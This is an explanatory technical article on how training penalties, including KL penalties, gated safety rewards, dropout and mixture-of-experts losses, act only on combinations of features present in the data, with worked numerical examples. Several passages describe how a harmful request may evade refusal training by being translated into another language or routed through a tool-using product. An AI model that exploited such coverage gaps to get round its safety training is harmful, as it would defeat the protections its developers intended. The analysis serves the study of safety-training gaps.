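# Training Penalties That Only Constrain Combinations Seen in the Data

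## What does it mean for a training constraint to depend on combinations in the data?

Developers use a training constraint to discourage some property or behaviour in a machine-learning model, such as very large internal weights or answers that help with a crime. For many constraints, the training software measures how badly the model breaks the constraint on each of a set of examples, then adjusts the model to reduce the violation. Such a constraint acts directly only on the kinds of situation in its examples. If every harmful request in the examples is an English chat message, the constraint does not act directly on a harmful request in Turkish, or on one that reaches the model while it can run commands on a computer. The problem has no single founding paper, and the relevant work is spread across research on regularization, distribution shift (differences between the training data and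 what a model meets in use), software testing and the safety training of language models.

### Loss, gradient descent and penalties

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights or parameters. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model this is usually a measure of how little probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the software draws a small batch of examples, works out for every weight how the loss on that batch would change if the weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, write the step as

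w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L(w_t, d_t)

Here w_t is the weights at step t, d_t is the batch, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the list of those rates of change), and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The data affect the step only through d_t, so a situation that never appears in a batch produces no gradient of its own.

A regularizer, or penalty, is a term that developers add to the training loss to discourage some property of the model. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents the classical version, a term that keeps the learned model simple. The word is now used more broadly, and Kukačka and colleagues apply it to any technique that helps a model do better on new data, including changes to the data or the architecture. They also note that a penalty doesn't need the right answer for each example, as the ordinary error term does. A developer can therefore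 compute a penalty on unlabelled inputs, though most penalties still need an input of some kind.

### The general formula

Penalties that different literatures write in different ways fit one common form:

R = E[g(x) r(model, x)]

Here x is one training example, such as a prompt. The function r(model, x) measures how badly the model misbehaves on x, and is zero when the model behaves as intended. The gate g(x) is 1 if x meets the condition for applying the penalty and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the data on which the developer computes the penalty. Training minimises the task loss plus λR, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

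In a batch of four examples, the gate might be open on two, with violations of 0.2 and 0.6, and closed on the other two, with violations of 0.9 and 0. The penalty would then be (0.2 + 0.6)/4 = 0.2. The largest violation, 0.9, would add nothing to the sum or the gradient because its gate is closed.

**Penalties on the weights alone** need no data. The standard example is weight decay, R(w) = ½‖w‖², which is half the sum of the squared weights. Its gradient is the weight itself, so each step shrinks every weight by the same fraction. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes how AdamW, a common optimizer, subtracts the learning rate times λ times the weight after the ordinary gradient step. The paper reports λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for training language models on large text collections. With a learning rate of 0.001, that removes one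 ten-thousandth of each weight per step, whatever the batch contains. In the general formula, g is 1 everywhere and r is the same for every x, so averaging over the data changes nothing. Weight decay therefore cannot miss a combination, but it constrains only the size of the weights, and nobody knows how to write "do not help with fraud" as a formula in the weights.

**Penalties averaged over a dataset** depend on the inputs the developer chose. Reinforcement learning of language models, in which a model writes responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, often includes a KL penalty. This is a penalty on how far the model's output distribution departs from a reference model's, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the quantity that training maximises as an average, over the prompts x in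 a dataset, of

expected reward − β KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over responses that the trained model itself produces. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and the trained model refuses it 50% of the time. Counting only "refuse" and "comply" as outcomes, the divergence is about 0.51. If the prompt is in the dataset, training pays for that drift. If it is not, the term is simply missing from the average and the drift costs nothing.

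The strength of this penalty varies a lot in practice. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained its reasoning model with a coefficient of 0.001, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent works that set the coefficient to zero.

**Gated penalties** apply only to examples that meet a condition. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a simple case. In the model's last stage of reinforcement learning, each general query belongs to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset and receives only that dataset's reward. A reward is a penalty with the sign reversed, so the safety reward acts as a gated penalty in which g is 1 for queries in the safety dataset and r rises as the safety score falls. The safety score does not affect the reward for queries in the helpfulness dataset.

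A gate can also depend on a network's features, which are internal quantities that track something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how early work on network internals treated networks as interpretable features joined by algorithms that people can follow. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects that are called features, among them single neurons, directions in the space of a layer's activity, and the entries of a dictionary that a second network learns from that activity. The choice among them affects how a developer implements the penalty, but the logic of the gate is the same. For example, the developer might penalise the interaction of two features only when both are active. The share of examples on which the gate is open is then the pair's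 co-activation frequency. Such a gate depends on the model as well as on x, so it can open or close on the same example as the weights change.

### Eight combinations

A context is the set of circumstances in which a model handles a request, such as the language of the conversation or the software the model can use. A combination, or co-occurrence, is a set of features, contexts or situation attributes present in the same example. Database research used the same concept earlier. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) uses the word "patterns" for combinations of values of some or all attributes. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. Three yes-or-no attributes give 8 full combinations, ten give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion.

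Three attributes are enough to show the problem: whether the request is harmful, whether the model has tools (programs it can operate, such as a browser or an email account), and whether the conversation is in English. Suppose a developer builds a safety dataset from English chats without tools. It includes harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

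| Harmful | Tools | Not in English | Example | In the safety dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | An English chat message asks how to forge a prescription | yes |
| yes | no | yes | The same question in Turkish | no |
| yes | yes | no | A user asks in English for a forged prescription, emailed to a pharmacy | no |
| yes | yes | yes | The same task in Turkish | no |
| no | no | no | An English chat message asks how prescriptions work | yes |
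| no | no | yes | The same question in Turkish | no |
| no | yes | no | A user asks in English for an email to the doctor about a renewal | no |
| no | yes | yes | The same task in Turkish | no |

The coverage gap is the set of combinations that can arise in use but were absent or very rare in the data on which the developer applied the constraint. In the table, these are the six of eight rows with a "no" in the last column. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures this gap as the share of value combinations in one dataset that do not appear in another. If all eight combinations arise in use, the share missing from the safety dataset is 6/8, or 0.75.

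Not all six matter equally for a given penalty. A penalty on answering harmful requests has its gate open only when the request is harmful, so its gap is the three harmful rows with a "no". The three harmless rows would matter for a penalty on needless refusals.

The gap is also specific to the constraint. Other stages of the same model's training may have included a great deal of Turkish text and months of tool use, which can make the model competent in the situations where the safety penalty never applied.

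Data that covers every value of each attribute can still miss combinations of values. Suppose the developer adds harmful and harmless examples of both English conversations with tools and Turkish conversations without them. Every attribute value now appears in the data, but Turkish conversations with tools are still missing. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation, which it calls compositional shift: every attribute value that occurs in use also occurs in training, but some combinations of values do not. Its running example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds. The training pictures cover three of the four combinations of bird type and background, leaving out waterbirds on land. The original chat-only dataset is a harder case because the value "has tools" never appears in it.

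### Absent, rare and unrecognised combinations

A combination that is absent from the data has no term in the average, so increasing λ or giving the combination extra weight has no effect. A rare combination does have a term, and its gradient changes the model, though in a plain average its influence shrinks with the combination's share of the data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes a corresponding distinction between attributes that the training data under-represent and attributes whose probability in training is exactly zero. It reports that the smallest group in the usual version of Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 1.2%. A developer can still count those pictures, weight them more heavily and test on pictures like them.

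A combination can be missing from a finite dataset even if the source can produce it. A combination that makes up one in 10,000 conversations will be missing from a random sample of 5,000 about 61% of the time. The penalty acts only on the sample, so the reason for the absence doesn't affect it. The reason does matter to the developer, because collecting more data from the same source would eventually turn up a rare combination, whereas collecting more English chats will never turn up a Turkish one.

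The penalty can also miss a combination that is present in the data if the gate does not recognise it. Suppose the dataset includes harmful Turkish requests, but the classifier that identifies harmful requests works well only in English. It labels the Turkish ones harmless, so g is 0 and the penalty does not apply to them. A tally of the dataset by language would still show the combination as covered. Adding more Turkish examples would not help until someone repaired the classifier.

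Wording can defeat a gate within a single language too. The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives two prompts that ask for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. One is worded like an engineering calculation, and the other more openly like a request for help with an explosive. A gate that depends on apparent intent can open for one and stay closed for the other. The paper's method scores the safety of the response instead of sorting prompts into those to answer and those to refuse. In the general formula, this makes the penalty depend less on g and more on r. Some gating remains, because the score applies to "each safety-related prompt" and uses the rules of that prompt's safety category. A prompt that nobody has identified as safety-related does not get this score.

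### Why the distinction matters for safety

The penalty on a chat-only English dataset can fall to zero without determining the model's behaviour in the six missing rows. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observed inputs, k^(n−m) rules agree with everything observed, and at any unobserved input they divide equally among the k outputs. Here, the eight combinations are the inputs, and "refuse" and "comply" are the outputs. Two combinations are in the data, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit it perfectly. For the harmful Turkish request with tools, 32 of these rules give "refuse" and 32 give "comply".

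The count shows only that the data do not determine what the model does in the missing rows. The 64 rules are not equally likely to result from gradient descent, and because the model uses the same weights for all eight combinations, training on English chats may well change its behaviour in Turkish. Any confidence that safe behaviour carries over has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how networks generalise or a direct test.

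A model can have a good average loss and still fail on rare combinations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, illustrate this with two hypothetical self-driving models that learn by imitating human drivers. Model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than model B but is much worse at rare hazards. Because hazards contribute little to the average loss, A can score better overall and still drive catastrophically worse. They point out that this failure can remain even with no estimation or optimization error. A larger sample from the same distribution would therefore not fix it.

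In many applications, a group that is rare in the training data is also rare in use, which limits the damage. We can't rely on this in safety training, because someone who wants a harmful answer can choose a combination that was rare or absent in the data by translating the request or submitting it through a product that gives the model tools. A combination's share of the training set is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will face it. A wrong response can also do more harm when the model has tools, because the model can send an email as well as describe it.

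## How strongly does a penalty act on a rare or absent combination?

A penalty can change a model's behaviour on a combination directly, through training examples that contain it, or through spillover from other examples. The direct effect depends on how common those examples are. Spillover occurs because a network uses many of the same weights for all its inputs.

### How frequency enters the gradient

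Sort the training examples by combination, and let p_c be the share that belongs to combination c. The average in the general formula becomes a weighted sum, and so does its gradient:

∇R = Σ_c p_c ∇R_c

where R_c is the average of g(x) r(model, x) within combination c. Suppose that harmful English chats make up a quarter of the examples and harmful Turkish requests with tools make up one in 10,000. If the gradients within the two groups are equally large, the English chats contribute 2,500 times as much to the average step. If the Turkish requests are absent, their p_c is 0 and they contribute nothing, however badly the model behaves on them.

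Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work out what this does to the speed of learning. In their deliberately simple problem, each class of example has its own weight w and its own loss ½w², and training minimises the average of these losses weighted by each class's frequency π. Every step multiplies the weight by 1 − απ, where α is the learning rate, so after t steps

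w^(t) = (1 − απ)^t w^(0)

With α = 1, a class with frequency 0.25 loses more than half its weight in three steps, while a class with frequency 0.0001 takes about 6,900 steps. Raising the learning rate does not solve this, because it makes training unstable on the most frequent class.

The same pattern appeared in real networks. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words. A second experiment added roughly 10,000 new classes of five images each to a standard set of handwritten digits, which had about 5,000 images in each of its ten classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, even though they held half the data. Small batches that missed the rare classes can't have been the cause, because each step used the whole dataset. These experiments used ordinary task losses, but the gradient of a penalty has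 the same form.

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. They usually use Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. In the simple problem, π then appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In experiments by Kunstner and colleagues, Adam made progress on both rare and frequent words. A newer optimizer, Muon, equalises the size of an update across the independent directions of a whole weight matrix. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that Muon learned rare classes better than Adam.

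The choice of optimizer therefore matters for rare combinations, though less than the simple problem suggests. The cancellation is complete only for a weight whose gradient comes from the rare combination alone. If frequent examples also use the weight, they largely determine the gradient size that Adam divides by. The direct gradient from an absent combination is zero, so rescaling cannot change it.

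### Spillover through shared weights

The gradient of a model's score on an example is a list with one entry for each weight. If two examples have similar gradients, the same weight changes raise both scores, so a training step that lowers one score also lowers the other. If no weight affects both scores, the step doesn't change the other score. If the gradients are opposed, the step raises the other score.

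To put this in symbols, let s(x) be a score for bad behaviour on input x and r(s) the penalty on that score. One gradient step on x changes the weights by −η r′(s(x)) ∇s(x), where r′ is the slope of the penalty. For a small step, the score on another input x* changes by

Δs(x*) ≈ −η r′(s(x)) K(x*, x), with K(x*, x) = ∇s(x*) · ∇s(x)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. K is the neural tangent kernel, a term from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Spillover is therefore the product of the learning rate, the slope of the penalty on the training example and the similarity of the two gradients. Once the model satisfies the penalty on x, the slope is zero and the spillover from x stops, even if x* is still far from safe.

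In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity during refusal training. They fine-tuned three language models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts after training, but the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that only look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The kernel between 25 harmful prompts and 25 of these harmless ones was high and stayed roughly stable throughout training. The measurement covers only the first token (word or piece of a word) of the response, and it uses an approximation because the full kernel of a large model is too big to compute.

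This is evidence that the effect of refusal training spreads well beyond its examples. The developer does not choose where it spreads, because two requests can have similar gradients in the model even if only one of them is harmful. A harmful request in Turkish could have gradients similar to those of its English counterpart, or very different ones.

### A worked example with an interaction weight

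Consider harmful requests only, and let a = 1 if the conversation is not in English and b = 1 if the model has tools. The model's bad-behaviour score, for which 0 is the intended value, is

s = w0 + wa·a + wb·b + wab·ab

The interaction weight wab affects s only when a and b are both 1. The developer penalises s² on (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and has no examples of (1,1). The other three weights start at 1, and wab starts at 3.

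| a | b | Score | At the start | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | w0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | w0 + wa | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | w0 + wb | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | w0 + wa + wb + wab | 6 | 3 |

The gradient of s is (1, a, b, ab), which is (1, 1, 0, 0) for (1,0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) for (1,1). The inner product of these two gradients is 2. The penalty's slope at (1,0) is 2s = 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on (1,0), which is in the data, lowers the score on the absent combination (1,1) by 0.01 × 4 × 2 = 0.08, from 6 to 5.92. It lowers the score on (1,0) by the same amount. A step on (1,1) would lower the score on (1,1) six times as much, by 0.01 × 12 × 4 = 0.48.

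The benefit ends when the three penalised scores reach 0. At that point w0, wa and wb must all be 0, but wab is still 3 because none of the three examples produces a gradient for it. The total penalty is now zero, so training stops with s(1,1) = 3.

Spillover can also make the score on the absent combination worse. If the weights start at w0 = 1, wa = −2, wb = −2 and wab = 3, the score on (1,1) starts at 0, which is what the developer wants. Training again drives the first three weights to 0, and s(1,1) rises to 3 because the penalty has removed the negative weights that were cancelling the interaction.

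The starting value matters because safety training usually begins with a model that has already learned a lot. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) find that a model whose trainable weights start at zero treats an unseen pair as the sum of its parts, with no interaction term. In the example, that would mean wab = 0 and a safe result.

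Now let (1,1) occur in a share p of the examples. To keep the algebra short, hold the other weights at 0, and add a pull of strength 0.01 towards the starting value. With a penalty strength of 1, training minimises

p·wab² + 0.01(wab − 3)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives wab = 3 × 0.01/(0.01 + p).

| Share of examples with (1,1) | Final score on (1,1) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.115 |
| 0.01 | 1.50 |
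| 0.001 | 2.73 |
| 0.0001 | 2.97 |
| 0 | 3 |

The changeover happens when p is about as large as the pull. At one example in 10,000, the penalty removes only 1% of the bad behaviour. A developer could get back to 0.115 by making the penalty 2,500 times stronger, but that would also strengthen the penalty on every other combination by the same factor. Adam doesn't help, because it changes how fast the weights approach the minimum but doesn't move the minimum.

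The pull represents anything that resists the penalty and does not depend on p, such as an explicit term that keeps the weights near their pretrained values. If the resistance comes from the same rare examples, both terms are multiplied by p, which cancels. The solution is then 0.03/1.01, or about 0.03, at any frequency above zero. The penalty's effect therefore depends on its share of the data relative to that of whatever opposes it.

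In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalise similar internal features for being active together. The features come from a network that learns to reconstruct a language model's activity. They note that the penalty's strength depends on how often the features appear in a batch. Yet when they compared 26 features, one for each initial letter, the fault that the penalty is meant to reduce was no more common for rare letters such as Q and X. This may be partly because the pressure to reconstruct a feature also grows with its frequency. The test is small, and all 26 letters occurred in the data, so it is evidence about rare features but not absent ones.

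### Weight decay acts without examples

Weight decay would remove the interaction weight, wab, even if the data contained no examples of (1,1). With a learning rate of 0.001 and the common strength of 0.1, wab falls from 3 to 1.5 in about 6,900 steps and to 0.02 in 50,000.

This helps only because zero happens to be the safe value of wab. Suppose instead that the task keeps wa = wb = 1.5, and that an interaction weight of −3 brings s(1,1) down to 0. Decay then shrinks the interaction weight towards 0, and the score rises towards 3. A penalty on the size of weights shrinks an interaction whether it causes harm or prevents it.

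Decay also weakens what a model has learned from rare examples. If the task pulls a weight towards a useful value with strength p while decay pulls it towards zero with strength 0.01, the weight ends at p/(p + 0.01) of the useful value. That is 96% at p = 0.25 and 1% at p = 0.0001. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports a matching pattern in language models, where the loss on rare tokens rose significantly as weight decay increased, while the loss on frequent ones hardly changed. Decay could weaken a refusal learned from a handful of examples just as much.

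Decay acts only on the weights developers apply it to. In *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) examined a public training run of OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers exempted the embedding table from decay. The table holds the numbers that represent each token at the model's input, and the typical size of its entries grew from 0.020 to 0.153 over 300,000 steps.

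Some implementations make the penalty depend on which features appear in the data. *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2017) describes a model with hundreds of millions of weights for features that are usually absent. Applying the penalty to all of them for every batch would take too much computation, so the software applies it only to the weights of features that appear in the batch. Such a system does not shrink the weight of a feature that never appears.

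### Dropout and rare features

Dropout is an early example of a penalty whose strength depends on how often a feature occurs. During training, the software sets each input feature to zero with probability δ and scales up the features it keeps, so that the average input stays the same. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that in logistic regression, a linear model that predicts a yes-or-no label, this is approximately the same as adding the penalty

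½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σ_i Σ_j q_i(1 − q_i) x_ij² β_j²

Here x_ij is the value of feature j in example i, β_j is its weight, and q_i is the predicted probability of a "yes". If the feature is zero in an example, its term is zero. Dropout therefore acts like a penalty that applies to each weight only in examples where its feature is present.

Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, replaced the approximation with an exact bound. When all other weights are zero, the penalty on a single weight can never exceed

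Pr(x_j ≠ 0) · δ · ln 2

and it approaches this limit as the weight grows without end. With δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.35 for a feature that is always present and 0.014 for one that is present in 4% of examples. Weight decay has no such ceiling.

Researchers saw this leniency as an advantage. In document classification, a word that occurs in few documents can reveal the topic almost by itself, and dropout lets the model give that word a large weight. Wager and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples where a useful feature was active, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Over all test examples, the difference was small, 55% against 53%.

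*Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* (Bengio, 2012) gives the opposite advice, arguing that developers should regularise the weight of a rarely active input more because few examples inform it. The disagreement is about prediction, where a rare feature may be either informative or noise. There is no comparable reason to weaken a penalty on harmful behaviour when the circumstances are rare.

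Helmbold and Long prove that if two features push the prediction in opposite directions on even one example with positive probability, the dropout penalty grows without limit as both weights are scaled up. But if the two features never occur together and the other weights are zero, each example involves at most one of the two weights. The single-weight calculation then applies to every example, so the total penalty stays below δ ln 2 however large both weights become.

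These results hold for linear models. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2017), by the same researchers, describes a small network with a hidden layer. The network's squared error on one example is 64 without dropout and averages 54 with it. The dropout penalty is the error with dropout minus the error without it, or −10, so here dropout rewards the weights it would be expected to discourage. In deep networks the penalty also depends on the labels, and frequency alone no longer determines its strength.

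### What the linear example leaves out

In the worked example, the list (1, a, b, ab) is fixed, so the kernel never changes. A deep network learns its own features, and its gradients change as it learns. The linear approximation remains good when the weights move little. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights and derive a bound on how far the fine-tuned model can depart from its linear approximation. They also note that ordinary fine-tuning does not always stay close to linear. Their penalty pulls the weights towards their starting point, as in the worked example. This makes spillover easier to predict, but it can also help to preserve an unsafe starting value.

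A small change to the example shows how much learned features can matter. Multiply the whole score by one more trainable weight u:

s = u(v0 + va·a + vb·b + vab·ab)

Suppose the starting values are u = 1, v0 = va = vb = 1 and vab = 3, which again give scores of 1, 2, 2 and 6, and the model trains on the same three combinations with very small steps. The value of u² − (v0² + va² + vb²) stays at 1 − 3 = −2 because u² and the sum in brackets shrink at the same rate. The penalty reaches zero only if u is 0 or the three v's are all 0. The three v's can't all be 0, because u² would then have to be −2. Training therefore drives u to 0, and the score on the absent combination falls from 6 to 0.

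A second network starts with u = 3, v0 = va = vb = 1/3 and vab = 1. The scores are again 1, 2, 2 and 6, but the constant is 9 − 1/3, or about 8.67. This time the three v's go to 0, and u and the score on (1,1) both end at about 2.94. The two networks give identical answers before training, so testing their outputs at that point could not tell them apart. After training on identical data, the first is safe on the absent combination, while the second keeps about half its bad behaviour.

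Changes in a network's features can also reduce spillover. Before refusal training, Lu and colleagues added a stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and prompts that only look harmful. This lowered the kernel between the two groups, and the models then made fewer needless refusals. By the same mechanism, training that pushes apart a model's representations of English and Turkish requests could weaken the spillover that an English safety dataset depends on.

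## What do activation-gated penalties leave free inside a network?

In the worked example, the developer's data lacked a combination. A combination of two parts of the network can also be missing, if no training example activates both. Some penalties compare two parts only on examples where both are active, so they don't directly constrain such a pair. This matters if a later input activates both.

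### Experts that share a token

A mixture-of-experts model has many small subnetworks, called experts, in some of its layers, and runs only a few of them on each token. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (Su and Liu, 2026) describes the usual routing. A router multiplies the token's internal vector by a matrix to get one score per expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of those experts' outputs. With eight experts and k = 2, each token activates one of 28 possible pairs.

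Experts can end up duplicating one another, which wastes capacity. To prevent this, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, add a loss that pushes the outputs of different experts towards being orthogonal, or at right angles, so that their inner product is zero. For tokens i and experts j and m, the loss is

L_o = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_{m≠j} ‖ ⟨x̃_ij, x̃_im⟩ / (⟨x̃_im, x̃_im⟩ + ε) · x̃_im ‖²

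x̃_ij = (output of expert j on token i) · 1{s_ij > 0}

The angle brackets denote inner products, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The expression inside the double bars is the part of expert j's output that points along expert m's output. If both outputs have length 1 and their inner product is 0.6, that part has length 0.6, and the term is its square, 0.36. The sum includes the pair in both orders, so the pair contributes 0.72.

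The last factor in the second line, the indicator 1{s_ij > 0}, is the gate. If the router doesn't send token i to expert j, the routing weight s_ij is zero and the indicator sets the expert's output to zero. The loss therefore pushes two experts apart only on tokens routed to both, however similar their outputs would have been on other tokens.

Guo and colleagues combined this loss with a second one that makes the router's scores vary more. They fine-tuned three open models, two from DeepSeek and one called Moonlight, separately for each of 11 benchmarks in mathematics, code and general knowledge. The combination cut their measure of overlap between experts by up to 45% and improved benchmark results by up to 23.79% over the same models with only the standard loss, which spreads tokens evenly across experts. Each new loss also helped when used alone.

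These results show that the gated loss is useful in the domains where the developer applies it. They are weak evidence about pairs of experts that never shared a training token, because the training and test data came from matching domains. The paper also notes that the orthogonality loss has no gradient for the router's weights. The loss changes the experts but does not train the router to avoid an overlapping pair, so a token from an unfamiliar context can still activate two experts that the loss never compared.

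### Why choosing the right experts involves every pair

Su and Liu analyse a cleaner version of the penalty. Let v_i be expert i's output on a given token, rescaled to length 1, and let T be a set of experts. Their penalty is

L_o(T) = Σ_{i∈T} Σ_{j∈T, j≠i} (v_i · v_j)²

If T is the set of active experts and L_o(T) is the penalty computed over them, the largest overlap between any two active experts is at most √(L_o(T)/2). The penalty does not limit the overlap between an active expert and an inactive one, or between two inactive ones.

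Their guarantee that the layer picks the right experts uses the sum over all experts, L_all. In the setting of the guarantee, the ideal output is a weighted sum of exactly k experts' outputs, all of length 1, and the layer scores each expert separately and takes the top k. It finds the right k experts if

α_min > (2k − 1) · α_max · √(L_all/2) + 2ε

Here α_min and α_max are the smallest and largest sizes of the weights in the ideal sum. This ε, unlike the one above, is the largest error in the scores relative to the size of each expert's inner product with the ideal output. With equal weights, exact scores and k = 2, the condition requires L_all to be below 2/9, or about 0.22. A single pair of experts with an overlap of 0.6 adds 0.72 to L_all and breaks the condition, even if the two have never been active together.

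The sum has to include inactive experts because the layer must rank them below the right ones. Suppose the ideal output is made by adding the outputs of experts 1 and 2, which are orthogonal and have length 1. Each has an inner product of 1 with the ideal output. Expert 3's output has an inner product of 0.6 with each of theirs, and therefore 1.2 with the ideal output. Expert 3 ranks first and displaces one of the right experts, even though the penalty on the pair that should have been active is zero.

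The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a layer can fail it and still choose well. Su and Liu examined a frozen Granite mixture-of-experts model with 1.33 billion parameters and did not train a model with the penalty. They found that the error in reconstructing the layer's output correlated more strongly with the error in predicting the next token when the experts overlapped less, with a rank correlation of 0.309 at low overlap and 0.046 at high overlap. This fits the theory, but it does not show that adding the penalty in training would help.

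### Superposition and an overlap of 0.6

The same problem arises for features within an ordinary layer. Researchers often model a layer's activity as a sum of directions, one for each feature, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, but networks appear to represent many more features than that by letting some directions overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement superposition if a decoder can still approximately recover each feature. Its example is Llama 3 8B, a language model that chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using an internal vector with 4,096 entries.

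Suppose that the directions v_i all have length 1 and that feature i is active at strength a_i. Projecting the layer's activity h onto the direction of feature j gives the reading

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

The first term is the feature's own strength. The other terms are interference from other active features, each proportional to the overlap v_j · v_i. If most features are inactive on most inputs, most of these interference terms are zero.

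Two features may have directions that overlap by 0.6 but never be active together in the training data. A penalty that applies only when both are active is then zero on every example, so it leaves the overlap at 0.6. The table gives the reading of feature 1 for each combination, for overlaps of 0.6 and −0.6.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | In the data? | Reading of feature 1, overlap 0.6 | Reading of feature 1, overlap −0.6 |
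|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The false reading of 0.6 in the second row does little harm on familiar data. If later layers filter out readings below 0.7, they respond to feature 1 when it is present but not to feature 2 alone. The overlap causes trouble in the third row, where both features fire at strength 1 and the projection reads 1.6 instead of 1.

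A negative overlap could be worse for safety. Suppose feature 1 tracks harmful requests, feature 2 tracks access to tools, and the model refuses when the reading of feature 1 exceeds 0.7. A harmful request gives a reading of 1 in a chat without tools, so the model refuses, but with tools the overlap lowers the reading to 0.4 and the model doesn't refuse. These numbers are invented, and a real network could correct the reading in a later layer, but the network has no training examples of the combination to learn that correction from.

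A gated penalty can also increase the overlap of an unseen pair. Suppose three features, A, B and C, must share a plane, and the data contain A with B and A with C, but never B with C. The penalty on co-active pairs reaches zero only if B and C are both at right angles to A, which in a plane puts B and C on the same line.

| Pair | Active together in the data? | Overlap with a penalty on co-active pairs | Overlap with a penalty on all pairs |
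|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | 0 | 0.5 or −0.5 |
| A and C | yes | 0 | 0.5 or −0.5 |
| B and C | no | 1 or −1 | 0.5 or −0.5 |

If the task requires the network to tell B from C, training will favour −1, which puts them in opposite directions. This works perfectly while only one of them is active at a time. If both fire at strength 1, they cancel, and neither can be detected in the layer's activity. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found such opposite pairs in small networks that had to store 12 features in six to ten dimensions.

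Penalising all three pairs equally lowers the sum of squared overlaps from 1 to 0.75, but it introduces interference into the two combinations that occur in the data. The effect will rarely be this stark in real layers, because they have far more than two dimensions and the task loss also affects the directions. Still, when space is short, overlap causes the least interference between features that the data never combine.

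### Reconstruction acts as a gated penalty

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break another network's activity into features. Its encoder turns the activity into a code, a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. The autoencoder is trained to make this sum match the original activity. The list of directions is called its dictionary.

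Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap alone is a poor measure of how much two such features interact. They define effective interference as the average, over the data, of the overlap times the two strengths. For a pair that is sometimes active together, it factors into

I_ij = ρ_ij · π_ij · M_ij

where ρ_ij is the overlap of the two directions, π_ij is the co-activation frequency, and M_ij is the average product of the two strengths when both features are active. If the features are never active together, the effective interference is zero whatever their overlap.

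Multiplying the three factors together can hide a rare but large interaction. Two features with an overlap of 0.6 have an effective interference of 0.0006 if they are active together on a tenth of inputs with an average product of 0.01, or on one input in 1,000 with an average product of 1. Costa and Tolooshams therefore keep the three factors as a separate profile for each pair. They also caution that the sign of the interference doesn't indicate whether it helps or harms the model's behaviour.

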